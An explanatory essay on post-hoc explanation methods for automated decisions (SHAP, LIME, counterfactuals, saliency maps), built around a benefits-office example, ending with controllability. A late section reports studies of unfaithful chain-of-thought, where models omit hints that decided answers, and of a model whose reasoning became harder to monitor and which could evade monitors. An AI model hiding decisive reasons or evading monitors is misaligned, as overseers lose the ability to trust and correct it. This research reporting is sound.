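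P is the set of all inputs and |P| is their number. The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the person's own values and the others have baseline values. S ∪ {i} is S with i added, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. An exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number (3! is 6), and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

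The baseline for Ms A is an applicant with neither risk sign, who scores 10. The two inputs can be ordered in two ways, and each order counts for half.

| Order | Late paperwork adds | Change of address adds |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork first | 10 (from 10 to 20) | 50 (from 20 to 70) |
| Address first | 40 (from 30 to 70) | 20 (from 10 to 30) |
| Average | (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 | (20 + 50) / 2 = 35 |

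The shares add up to 60, the difference between 10 and 70. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*, and they prove that only one way of dividing the score has both this property and two others. The second property is that an absent input gets no share. The third is that an input's share doesn't shrink if the model changes so that the input has at least as much effect as before in every combination of inputs.

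This uniqueness applies only once someone has chosen the baseline. SHAP normally starts from the model's average output over a sample of people, called the background. If the background contained equal numbers of the four kinds of applicant, the baseline would be 32.5, and Ms A's shares would be 16.25 for the paperwork and 21.25 for the address. If the baseline were instead an applicant who was also late but had not moved, her shares would be 0 and 50. All of these figures are right, but they compare Ms A with different baselines, and she can't tell which one the office used unless the letter states it.

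Every extra input also doubles the number of groups to consider, so the software usually works with a sample of them or takes a shortcut for a particular type of model, such as TreeSHAP for models made of decision trees. Another version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with the fitting weights set so that the result is the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's own weights are heuristic and do not generally produce these values.

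Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from the background data. It commonly assumes that the inputs are independent. The network may then score people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years of employment.

### Why the shares do not predict a correction

Suppose Ms A finds a receipt that proves her paperwork arrived on time. Her letter lists 25 points for late paperwork, so she subtracts 25 from 70 and gets 45. That is still above the threshold of 40, so she concludes that correcting the record would not help. But with the corrected record, the network would give her a score of 30, and the office would drop the investigation.

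The Shapley calculation is correct. It splits the 30 points that come from the combination equally, so the paperwork gets 25 points (10 + 15) and the address gets 35 (20 + 15). But those 30 points exist only while both signs are present. When Ms A corrects her paperwork, she loses all 30 along with the paperwork's own 10, so her score falls by 40.

Dividing up the decision instead of the score doesn't solve the problem. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that decisions with identical shares can require different corrections. At the benefits office, suppose an investigation counts as 1 and no investigation as 0. With the threshold at 40, each of Ms A's two signs gets half, and correcting either would clear her. If the office lowered the threshold to 20, each sign would still get half, but either one alone would be enough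 for an investigation, so she would have to correct both.

In another example, the input with the largest share of the score has no effect on the decision, because the other inputs alone take the score past the threshold.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods whose shares add up to the difference from the baseline and which treat separate effects separately, as SHAP does. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who knows only an input's share cannot count on doing better than a random guess about whether raising that input would raise or lower the output. The theorem does not apply to linear models, where a share is the input's weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model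 repeatedly to find out, though for Ms A one run with the corrected paperwork would be enough.

### The change that would alter the result

A *counterfactual explanation* is the result of such a search, and describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant it refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. Ms A has two counterfactuals. She would have scored 30 if her paperwork had been on time, or 20 without the change of address, and the office would not have investigated her in either case.

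To find a counterfactual, the program starts with the person's data x and a desired output y′, and looks for altered data x′ that make

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is a penalty for moving far from the real case. λ, which here has nothing to do with the price of a model's size, sets the importance of reaching the target. The program raises it until the output is close enough. Starting from several random points can produce several different counterfactuals.

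The user has to choose the distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by a measure of how much that input typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. A £1,000 change in income then adds little to the distance if incomes vary widely. Using this distance also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

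Researchers tested their choice of distance measure on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. For a student with an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they asked what inputs would have led to an average prediction. Ordinary squared distance gave an answer with a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Their own measure kept the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

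Two of the five students in the examples were Black, and the counterfactuals for both changed their race to white, which was evidence that the network used race. If race had stayed the same, that would not have shown that the network ignored it, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs a result depends on.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that reverses the decision when all of them change, but not when any of them stays the same. Their program replaces inputs with default values, such as the population average, starting with the replacements that lower the score most. Once the decision changes, the program removes unneeded inputs from the set. Users can set a penalty for each change. If changing sex carries an infinite penalty, for example, a man with a high risk of a heart attack gets advice about his habits instead of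 learning that a woman would not have received the warning.

These preferences can work against the person affected. If the office thinks punctuality is easiest to change, it may tell Ms A only that on-time paperwork would have cleared her. This is true but gives her no reason to check her address record, where the clerk made the mistake. If the office gave her both counterfactuals, she would know that each entry was worth disputing.

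The office can verify any counterfactual by running the altered file through the network. This shows what the model would decide, but the applicant may not get that result in practice, because changing one input can change others. If she raises her income by changing jobs, for example, her length of employment may also change.

### Maps over images

For images, the usual explanation is a *saliency map*, a picture of the same size in which the brightest points mark the most influential pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) start with a trained network, an image and the network's score for that image on a class such as "dog". They calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise or fall if each pixel changed very slightly. This takes one pass backwards through the network, using the same technique as in training. For each pixel,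 they keep the largest value among the colour channels, ignoring plus and minus signs, and draw the map from those values.

Making a gradient-based saliency map requires access to the inside of the network, which a vendor may refuse. The map shows only where a tiny change to the picture would affect the network's score most. In a facial-recognition case, the map may highlight the area around the eyes, but an investigator could not tell from this whether the network relied on the eyes' shape, their colour or a shadow.

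The user chooses which class to explain and often how to reduce noise in the map. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the maps of several slightly altered copies of the image. Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline image, usually all black. It averages the gradients along a path from the baseline to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore scores zero, even if it is part of the shape the network recognised.

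The benefits table shows how the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients differ. Let p stand for late paperwork and a for a change of address. The formula 10 + 10p + 20a + 30pa gives the table's four scores when p and a are 0 or 1, and also allows values in between. At Ms A's position, the gradients for p and a are 40 and 50, the same as LIME's amounts in its narrowest neighbourhood. Integrated Gradients, starting from an applicant with neither sign, gives 25 and 35, the same as SHAP. The 25 would mislead Ms A in the same way as SHAP's.

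Other methods work with larger areas than single pixels. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes Grad-CAM as using gradients from the network's last convolutional layer, where the units respond to whole regions. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) takes a simpler approach, covering parts of the image and recording how the output changes. This approach needs no access to the network's internals, but someone has to choose the size of the covered area and what to cover it with.

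### Finding faults during development

All four families can help developers find faults before anyone uses a model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted online newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right 94 per cent of the time on test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On websites about the same two subjects, the program was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words was right 69.0 per cent of the time on the websites, but did worse than the original on the newsgroup test.

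"Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier, the paper that introduced LIME, describes a deliberately bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. It was trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten of its predictions. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of the change may come from looking at the same pictures a second time, and reliance on snow is an unusually easy fault to recognise.

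A developer can check a suspicious explanation by removing the suspect input, retraining the model and testing it on new data, so a misleading explanation wastes some time. Ms A cannot run such a test, so an explanation that is good enough for the vendor's engineers may not be good enough for her letter.

The families also help find different kinds of fault. If address changes regularly had large SHAP values across thousands of applicants, the office would have a reason to inspect the address feed. A saliency map could show that a medical model was responding to a watermark on an X-ray instead of the patient's lungs. Counterfactuals that often change applicants' nationality would be a reason to look for discrimination. LIME is particularly convenient for text because developers can read the influential words.

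### Methods in use

SHAP is the most common of these methods in several recent surveys. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms. Of those that used AI, 81 per cent used some explanation method. The most common were general rankings of input importance (72 per cent) and SHAP (64 per cent). In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 of 15 experts on language software had used SHAP, 7 had used LIME and 6 had used gradient-based methods.

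*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found SHAP in 17 papers and Grad-CAM in 7. The type of data partly explains the difference. In Alzheimer's research, researchers mainly use SHAP and LIME on tabular data and Grad-CAM on brain scans, according to *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026).

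*XAI-Arena* (2026) lists SHAP, LIME and the counterfactual program DiCE among the common methods. It also lists two methods that describe a model as a whole. Partial dependence plots show how predictions vary with one input, and permutation importance measures how much each input contributes to accuracy. None of these sources covers welfare offices or courts, and a method's popularity among developers does not show that the people affected by a decision ever receive the explanations.

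Users can also leave the choices to the software. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) kept the standard libraries' default settings to compare methods on equal terms. LIME made 5,000 altered copies and reported the top ten inputs, Kernel SHAP used a background of 100 cases, and Integrated Gradients started from zero. Defaults make results easier to reproduce, but a benefits office that accepts them lets the software's programmers decide whom Ms A is compared with.

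Regulators have begun to mention these tools by name. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) summarises guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Under this guidance, an insurer might deploy a complex AI system only together with tools such as Shapley values or LIME. The association also asks insurers to recognise the tools' limits and to consider a simpler model when the risks are high.

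## Whether the explanations are faithful

Premise (2) is that post-hoc explanations do not reliably give the actual grounds for a decision. Rudin has two main reasons for this. An explanation cannot match a black box in every case, and even where it does match, it may reach the same output in a different way. The second problem is more serious because comparing outputs won't reveal it.

### The argument from imitation

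Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If people could read the imitation and it matched the black box's output for every possible person, the office could replace the black box with it. So as long as the office still needs the black box, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. At that rate, in an office that opens 500 investigations, about 50 letters would be based on an imitation that got the person's result wrong.

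But the office can find out which 50. It still has the network, so it can run Ms A's file through both models before writing to her. If the network gives her 70 and the imitation gives her 30, the staff know that the imitation fails in her case and can hold back the letter. If both give her 70, the staff still can't tell from the scores whether the imitation reached that number in the same way as the network.

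### The same output on different grounds

*Fidelity* is how often an explanation gives the same output as the model it explains. *Faithfulness* is whether the explanation correctly describes what the model computed. Rudin illustrates the difference with models that predict rearrest, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because those factors are correlated with race in the data, an explanation could match the predictions fairly well with a rule that predicts rearrest because the person is Black. That explanation would have high fidelity but would give judges and defendants a false account of the model.

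Rudin thinks that ProPublica, the news organisation that investigated COMPAS, made a mistake of this kind. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and Rudin considers it entirely possible that race plays no part in it beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

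Suppose, for example, that a secret score depends only on age, giving 9 to everyone under 25 and 3 to everyone else. In the data, people in group X are either 20 or 40, and everyone in group Y is 30. An analyst who fits a linear formula to the scores, using age and group, gets 15 minus 0.3 for each year of age, minus another 3 for members of group Y.

| Person | Secret score | Analyst's formula |
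|---|---|---|
| Group X, aged 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Group X, aged 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Group Y, aged 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Group Y, aged 20 (not in the data) | 9 | 6 |

The formula has perfect fidelity on everyone in the data, yet it relies on group membership, which the secret score ignores. Someone could find this mistake only by running the secret score on a 20-year-old from group Y. ProPublica could not run such tests on COMPAS.

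Rudin's point is about the formula's inputs and does not show that COMPAS treats everyone equally well. Researchers found its more frequent false predictions for Black defendants by comparing its predictions with later charges, so that finding doesn't depend on a model that imitates COMPAS.

Rudin suggests that researchers call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. A letter could then accurately tell Ms A that recent movers tend to get high scores, without presenting this as the reason for her own score.

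### Explanations that do not copy the whole model

The argument from imitation applies to explanations that try to cover every case. LIME only has to match the network near Ms A's application. Babic and colleagues compare this to a straight line that touches a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. They call LIME's output a rationalisation because the line is drawn after the fact and another applicant would get a different one, so they don't offer the comparison as a defence of LIME.

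This criticism seems too harsh. A car's speed at noon is a true fact about a journey, even if the speed changes later. Similarly, LIME can accurately describe how the network behaves close to one case, as long as the reader knows how far "close" extends. That is hard to know for Ms A, because her paperwork was either late or on time, with nothing in between.

Counterfactuals are a better reply to Rudin. If the office tells Ms A that the network would have given her 30 had her paperwork been on time, it is describing a single run of the network, so the statement is exactly true and not an imitation of the network. Counterfactuals also avoid the mistake about race, because the office can change only inputs that the network takes. If race is not among them, the office cannot use a counterfactual to cite race as the reason.

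However, an explanation can be true and still leave out too much. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky with two saliency maps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same. Both may correctly show which pixels matter without showing what the network does with them. Rudin also criticises researchers for showing maps only for the correct label. If the maps for all labels look alike, a sensible-looking map for the correct one is not evidence that the network works well, because readers would see the same map even if the network were always wrong.

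### Methods that disagree about one case

If these methods reliably found the grounds for a result, different methods should agree about the same result. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees considered methods to disagree when they picked different inputs as most important, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the result. They didn't mind if the numbers differed, because the methods use different scales.

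The researchers turned these answers into measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the k most important inputs that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only the inputs that also have the same rank in both. They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, news text and photographs.

One of the tables had seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants and a label for whether COMPAS had rated the person high or low risk. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but that means little here because the researchers compared the top five of seven inputs, and any two such lists must share at least three. On the news text, where every word is an input, most pairs of methods put fewer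 than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position.

For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both worked with patches of the image, shared 95 per cent of their top patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both worked with single pixels, had almost no rank correlation (0.001).

Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they may be answering different questions. LIME gave Ms A's late paperwork 40 points in a narrow neighbourhood and SHAP gave it 25, and both figures were correct. Some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured must be of this kind. Such disagreement is still a problem for premise (1), because someone has to pick the question, and the experts seem to have no good way to do so. The researchers showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used such methods, and asked which they would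 rely on when the two disagreed. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

One response to disagreement between explanation methods has been to train the network so that they agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something the developer can set during training. This may spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both leave out what matters. LIME and SHAP both give Ms A's change of address more weight than her paperwork, and neither shows her that correcting the paperwork would be enough.

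### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that doesn't require a correct map, which is to replace the network's parameters with random numbers. This erases everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned.

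They replaced the network's parameters with random values layer by layer, starting next to the output, and redrew the maps at each step. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, even when all the parameters were random. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without any learning.

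Integrated Gradients gave a less clear result. Its maps of a bird still looked like the bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the pixels' scores were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for a label might now count against it, which anyone judging by eye would have missed.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken its maps for sensible explanations.

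*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later judged particular methods less harshly, showing that the test results depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains only one object, a map may have little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The researchers therefore made images with two objects and trained networks to label them by one of the two. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network.

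So the 2018 results do not justify permanently rejecting Guided Backpropagation. Passing these tests also does not show that a map is right, since a map can change when the network changes and still be misleading. The warning against assessing maps by eye has held up best, and a judge looking at a map from a facial-recognition system would have little to rely on besides how it looks.

### Limits on dividing up a score

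Under the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, an input's share may reveal nothing about the effect of changing that input. The reason is easiest to see with a single input. Suppose a network scores people on income alone and its average score is 40. Someone who scores 50 gets a share of 10 for income, because the shares have to add up to the difference. The score may be rising with income at that point in one network and falling in another, but the share is 10 in both, so this person can't tell from it whether earning more would help. The proof works in the same way for many inputs. For any behaviour near a person and any share, it constructs a model that has both, by adjusting the model's output somewhere far from that person.

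The theorem requires that the input can vary around the person's value and that the baseline includes cases outside that range. The possible models must also be flexible enough to bend in this way, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem doesn't apply to the benefits table because its inputs are only yes or no, although Ms A ran into a similar problem when she subtracted her 25 points.

This is a worst-case result, and a network trained on real data might behave better. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight table and image datasets and varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on the simpler tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The paper also proves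 that gradients always work for sufficiently small changes, but this is more useful to developers than to someone who needs to know whether £200 more income would matter.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. The proof starts from the Rashomon effect. Suppose rent arrears and unpaid bills nearly always occur together in the office's files. One training run may produce a network that relies mostly on arrears, and the next an equally accurate network that relies mostly on bills. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to swap the two inputs, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the networks, and a ranking that calls the two inputs a tie is incomplete.

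A computer program checked the proof, so the derivation is probably sound. The result is less damaging to opponents of premise (2) than the paper's title suggests, because a faithful ranking of one particular network may still exist. But if the office retrains its network every year, an applicant with the same file and the same score could get a different main reason from one year to the next.

### When the explainer has a stake in the outcome

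In the tests so far, the people producing the explanations wanted them to be right. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines cases where they don't. In a *cooperative* context, such as debugging, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an *adversarial* context, such as a refused loan, the bank has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest, because the customer may use it to challenge the refusal.

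According to Bordt and colleagues, the bank can act on this preference without lying because it picks the explanation method and its settings. It may also pick the people the method compares the customer with, and it trains the model, whose exact shape affects the explanation too. The researchers applied four methods to one person's result from a single model with 12 inputs. SHAP gave a large share to the first input, while the counterfactual program DiCE ranked the ninth input highest. A bank could send either explanation and truthfully name the method that produced it. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a vendor can make a biased model look fair in LIME and SHAP explanations.

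Outsiders would find such a choice hard to challenge, because they can check at most whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and all four may pass that check. If outsiders have enough access to do more, Bordt and colleagues think they should test the decisions directly instead of the explanations.

The argument rests partly on a stronger claim, that a complicated black box generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a result. The network does perform a definite calculation, and its engineers could print every step, but there is no single correct way to reduce that calculation to a few inputs and their weights. Anyone who demands the actual reasons under premise (1) therefore has to say what kind of summary would count, or insist on a model that needs no summary.

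Bordt and colleagues show that interested parties have the means and the motive to choose convenient explanations, but they don't show that banks or welfare offices regularly do so. A benefits office also has a reason to find faulty address records, since useless investigations cost money, though once Ms A complains it may want to defend the one it has opened. A regulator could reduce the office's freedom by specifying the method, the settings and the comparison group in advance. The office could then no longer pick the explanation that suits it for Ms A's letter, but someone would still have to justify the regulator's choice, and the office would still control how the network is trained. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an authority unwilling to allow any such discretion must forbid the black box.

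### Reasons written by language models

Language models seem to avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations because they can write their reasons in ordinary sentences. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to write a long series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. Unlike a SHAP value, the chain comes before the result and can influence it, because the model produces each new word from all the text so far.

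But the chain of thought is not a record of the model's calculation. Anything else in the model's instructions and documents can affect the answer without appearing in the chain. Suppose Ms A's file contains a caseworker's remark that she "seems the type". A language model recommends an investigation and writes two sensible paragraphs about late paperwork and a change of address. If the model would not have recommended an investigation without the remark, the paragraphs omit a decisive cause. Training that rewards correct answers does not particularly encourage the model to mention such causes.

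Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by giving the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint at one of the answers. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and information that the model was not supposed to have. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of faithfulness.

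Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning mentioned the hint in between 39.7 per cent of these cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The type of training and the model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was only 53.9 per cent when the hint was an answer suggested by the user. In a welfare office, the closest equivalent to such a hint is probably an opinion in a file.

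These percentages depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A simple keyword search also found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains acknowledged the hint, compared with only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. The gap could also arise because final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, it matters to Ms A, because an office would be more likely to send her the final answer than the chain.

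Hints are artificial, so the rates in ordinary use may be different. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models without hints, using pairs of reversed questions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. One answer must be yes and the other no. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 99 per cent of the time, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the second question 63 per cent of the time. In the paper's example of that second answer, the model's reasoning did not mention hemispheres and relied instead on the claim that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

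The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one version and the error matched a general bias towards answering yes or no to that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 per cent of 4,834 pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had 0.04 per cent, or two pairs. Tests of the models' internal activity suggested that part of the bias preceded the reasoning, although the researchers acknowledge that they have not established cause and effect.

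The same two models therefore look bad in Anthropic's study and very good in this one. The figures do not conflict, because Anthropic counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the many in which nothing was leading the model towards a wrong answer. Their method also detects only reasoning that is inconsistent across a pair, so it would miss a model that was consistently swayed by caseworkers' remarks.

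### Informative but incomplete

Written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain can be informative without mirroring the model's internal calculation, as long as its contents tend to go along with the behaviour that people are watching for. An auditor who reads thousands of chains can discover that caseworkers' opinions influence decisions, even if only half of the affected chains mention them. Ms A has only her own chain, which may not mention the caseworker's opinion even if it affected the decision in her case.

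Researchers call this usefulness to a monitor *monitorability*, and it can decline. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's warning of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models". According to a passage from the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chains of thought contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

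According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the findings that Astra could evade monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside text about something else, and in its overall tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, but the main finding, that Astra could evade monitors, is easier to believe because it is unflattering to the company.

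The decline may continue for technical reasons. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer read any of the reasoning steps.

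Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that makes written reasoning faithful by construction. The language model translates a question into a short computer program, and an ordinary computer runs the program to get the answer, so the program is the actual basis of the result. A benefits office could use a language model to turn Ms A's documents into a yes or no for each risk sign and then apply the four-line table. The model might still misread a document, but Ms A could see the entry and dispute it. The method doesn't work for open-ended judgements that nobody can write as a program, and an office that uses it has in effect gone back to an interpretable model.

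### How much of the premise survives

Premise (2) is well supported for imitations, shares, saliency maps and written chains of reasoning. Each can be accurate in some sense, but the person who receives one usually cannot tell whether it contains the reasons that decided the case. Newer studies of language models give more varied results than the older work on saliency maps, and some models do quite well. Even at the best rate in Young's study, 89.9 per cent, about one affected person in ten would not receive the decisive reason.

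Counterfactuals are the exception. Correcting either record would clear Ms A, so her two counterfactuals together show that the office is investigating her because of the combination of the two records. That is the full ground for the decision, although it doesn't explain why the score is exactly 70. The office can find this ground by running the network four times, without understanding how it works inside. A defender of post-hoc explanations can fairly say that premise (2) is false in a case this small.

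With thirty inputs, there could be millions of such corrections. The office would have to choose a few, and each would be true but give only part of the grounds. For complicated models, then, only a narrower form of the premise holds. Checked counterfactuals reliably give some of the grounds, but no current method reliably gives all of them, and the authority whose decision is in question usually chooses what to leave out.

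## What controllability means

Premise (3) is that even a true account of the grounds for a decision doesn't correct anything by itself. Ms A can get off the investigation list only if someone changes something in the system.

### Observing a system and changing it

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) sets two conditions for controllability. The system must show its state to a controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A *controller* is an authorised person or another external agent, such as a monitoring program. Controllers act through *control points*, parts of the interface such as a switch or a software function. At the benefits office, a button that takes an applicant off the investigation list would be a control point.

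The system can show its state through observable characteristics that an ordinary log can record, without showing the model's reasoning. A screen with Ms A's score, her two inputs and the date of the calculation might be enough, even if a neural network produced the score. A system can therefore be controllable in ISO/IEC's sense without being interpretable.

In a *transfer of control*, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. If the office signs a contract that lets only the vendor edit the scoring rule, control of the rule passes to the vendor, even though every applicant gets the same score the next day. Handovers can also leave people confused about who is in charge. A caseworker may think the software is holding Ms A's case for review when the software will open an investigation unless someone objects.

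The *cost of control* includes the time and other resources an intervention uses, and its side effects. In the earlier example, 300 of 10,000 applicants had incorrect claims, and a black box found 150 of them in 500 investigations. The manager's simplest control is to switch the scoring off, but the cost of doing so here is high. If the office then picks 500 files at random, it can expect to find about 15 incorrect claims, so it would miss about 135 more than before and investigate about 135 more honest people.

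The ISO/IEC definition does not specify who controls the system. Both a system that only the vendor can correct and one that any caseworker can correct meet the definition, so it matters exactly what each person can change.

### Five things to control in one case

The table shows five possible interventions in Ms A's case and who has the power to make them at this office.

| What changes | Effect on Ms A | Who can change it |
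|---|---|---|
| Her record | Correcting the address lowers her score from 70 to 20 | Caseworker |
| Her result | She leaves the list, but her score stays at 70 | Caseworker |
| The scoring rule | Removing the 30 points for the combination lowers her score to 40 | Developer |
| The threshold | She leaves the list only if it rises above 70 | Authority |
| Whether the office uses the system | Random checks have a 5 per cent chance of picking her | Authority |

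Correcting the record removes the mistake, but overruling the result helps her only until the software next scores her file, unless someone records the decision so that it lasts.

Removing the extra 30 points affects everyone with both risk signs, and it may not help any of them. Ms A would still score 40, which is enough for an investigation, but a developer who didn't know the threshold might think the change had cleared her. The threshold is also a cruder control than it appears, because the four-line table produces only the scores 10, 20, 30 and 70. Raising the threshold from 40 to 60 changes nothing, and raising it to 71 ends all investigations.

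Ms A's name does not appear in the last column. She can bring her lease and ask the caseworker to correct the record, and she can hand in her papers on time next year, but everything else depends on other people. Their powers may be divided differently elsewhere, for instance if a law sets the threshold or the vendor runs the whole system.

### Why a description leaves the outcome as it was

Explanation software takes a model and a person's file and returns text, numbers or a picture. It leaves the file, the rule, the threshold and the list unchanged. An explanation can help a controller observe the system, but it does not itself change the system's state. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on AI in the public sector, makes a similar distinction between explanations, which give people the information they need to contest a decision, and redress mechanisms, which let them contest it.

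A defender of post-hoc explanations could call this premise trivial, since nobody expects a letter to correct a database. The premise is close to true by definition, but it matters because an authority that has sent Ms A an accurate letter has not yet met the second requirement of premise (1), a way to get errors corrected.

Premise (3) also applies to Rudin's alternative. Reading an interpretable model is another way of observing it, and reading even a clear benefits table does not correct a wrong address. Premise (3) is therefore no reason to prefer interpretable models to post-hoc explanations. That preference needs support from premise (2) or from an argument that interpretable models are easier to correct.

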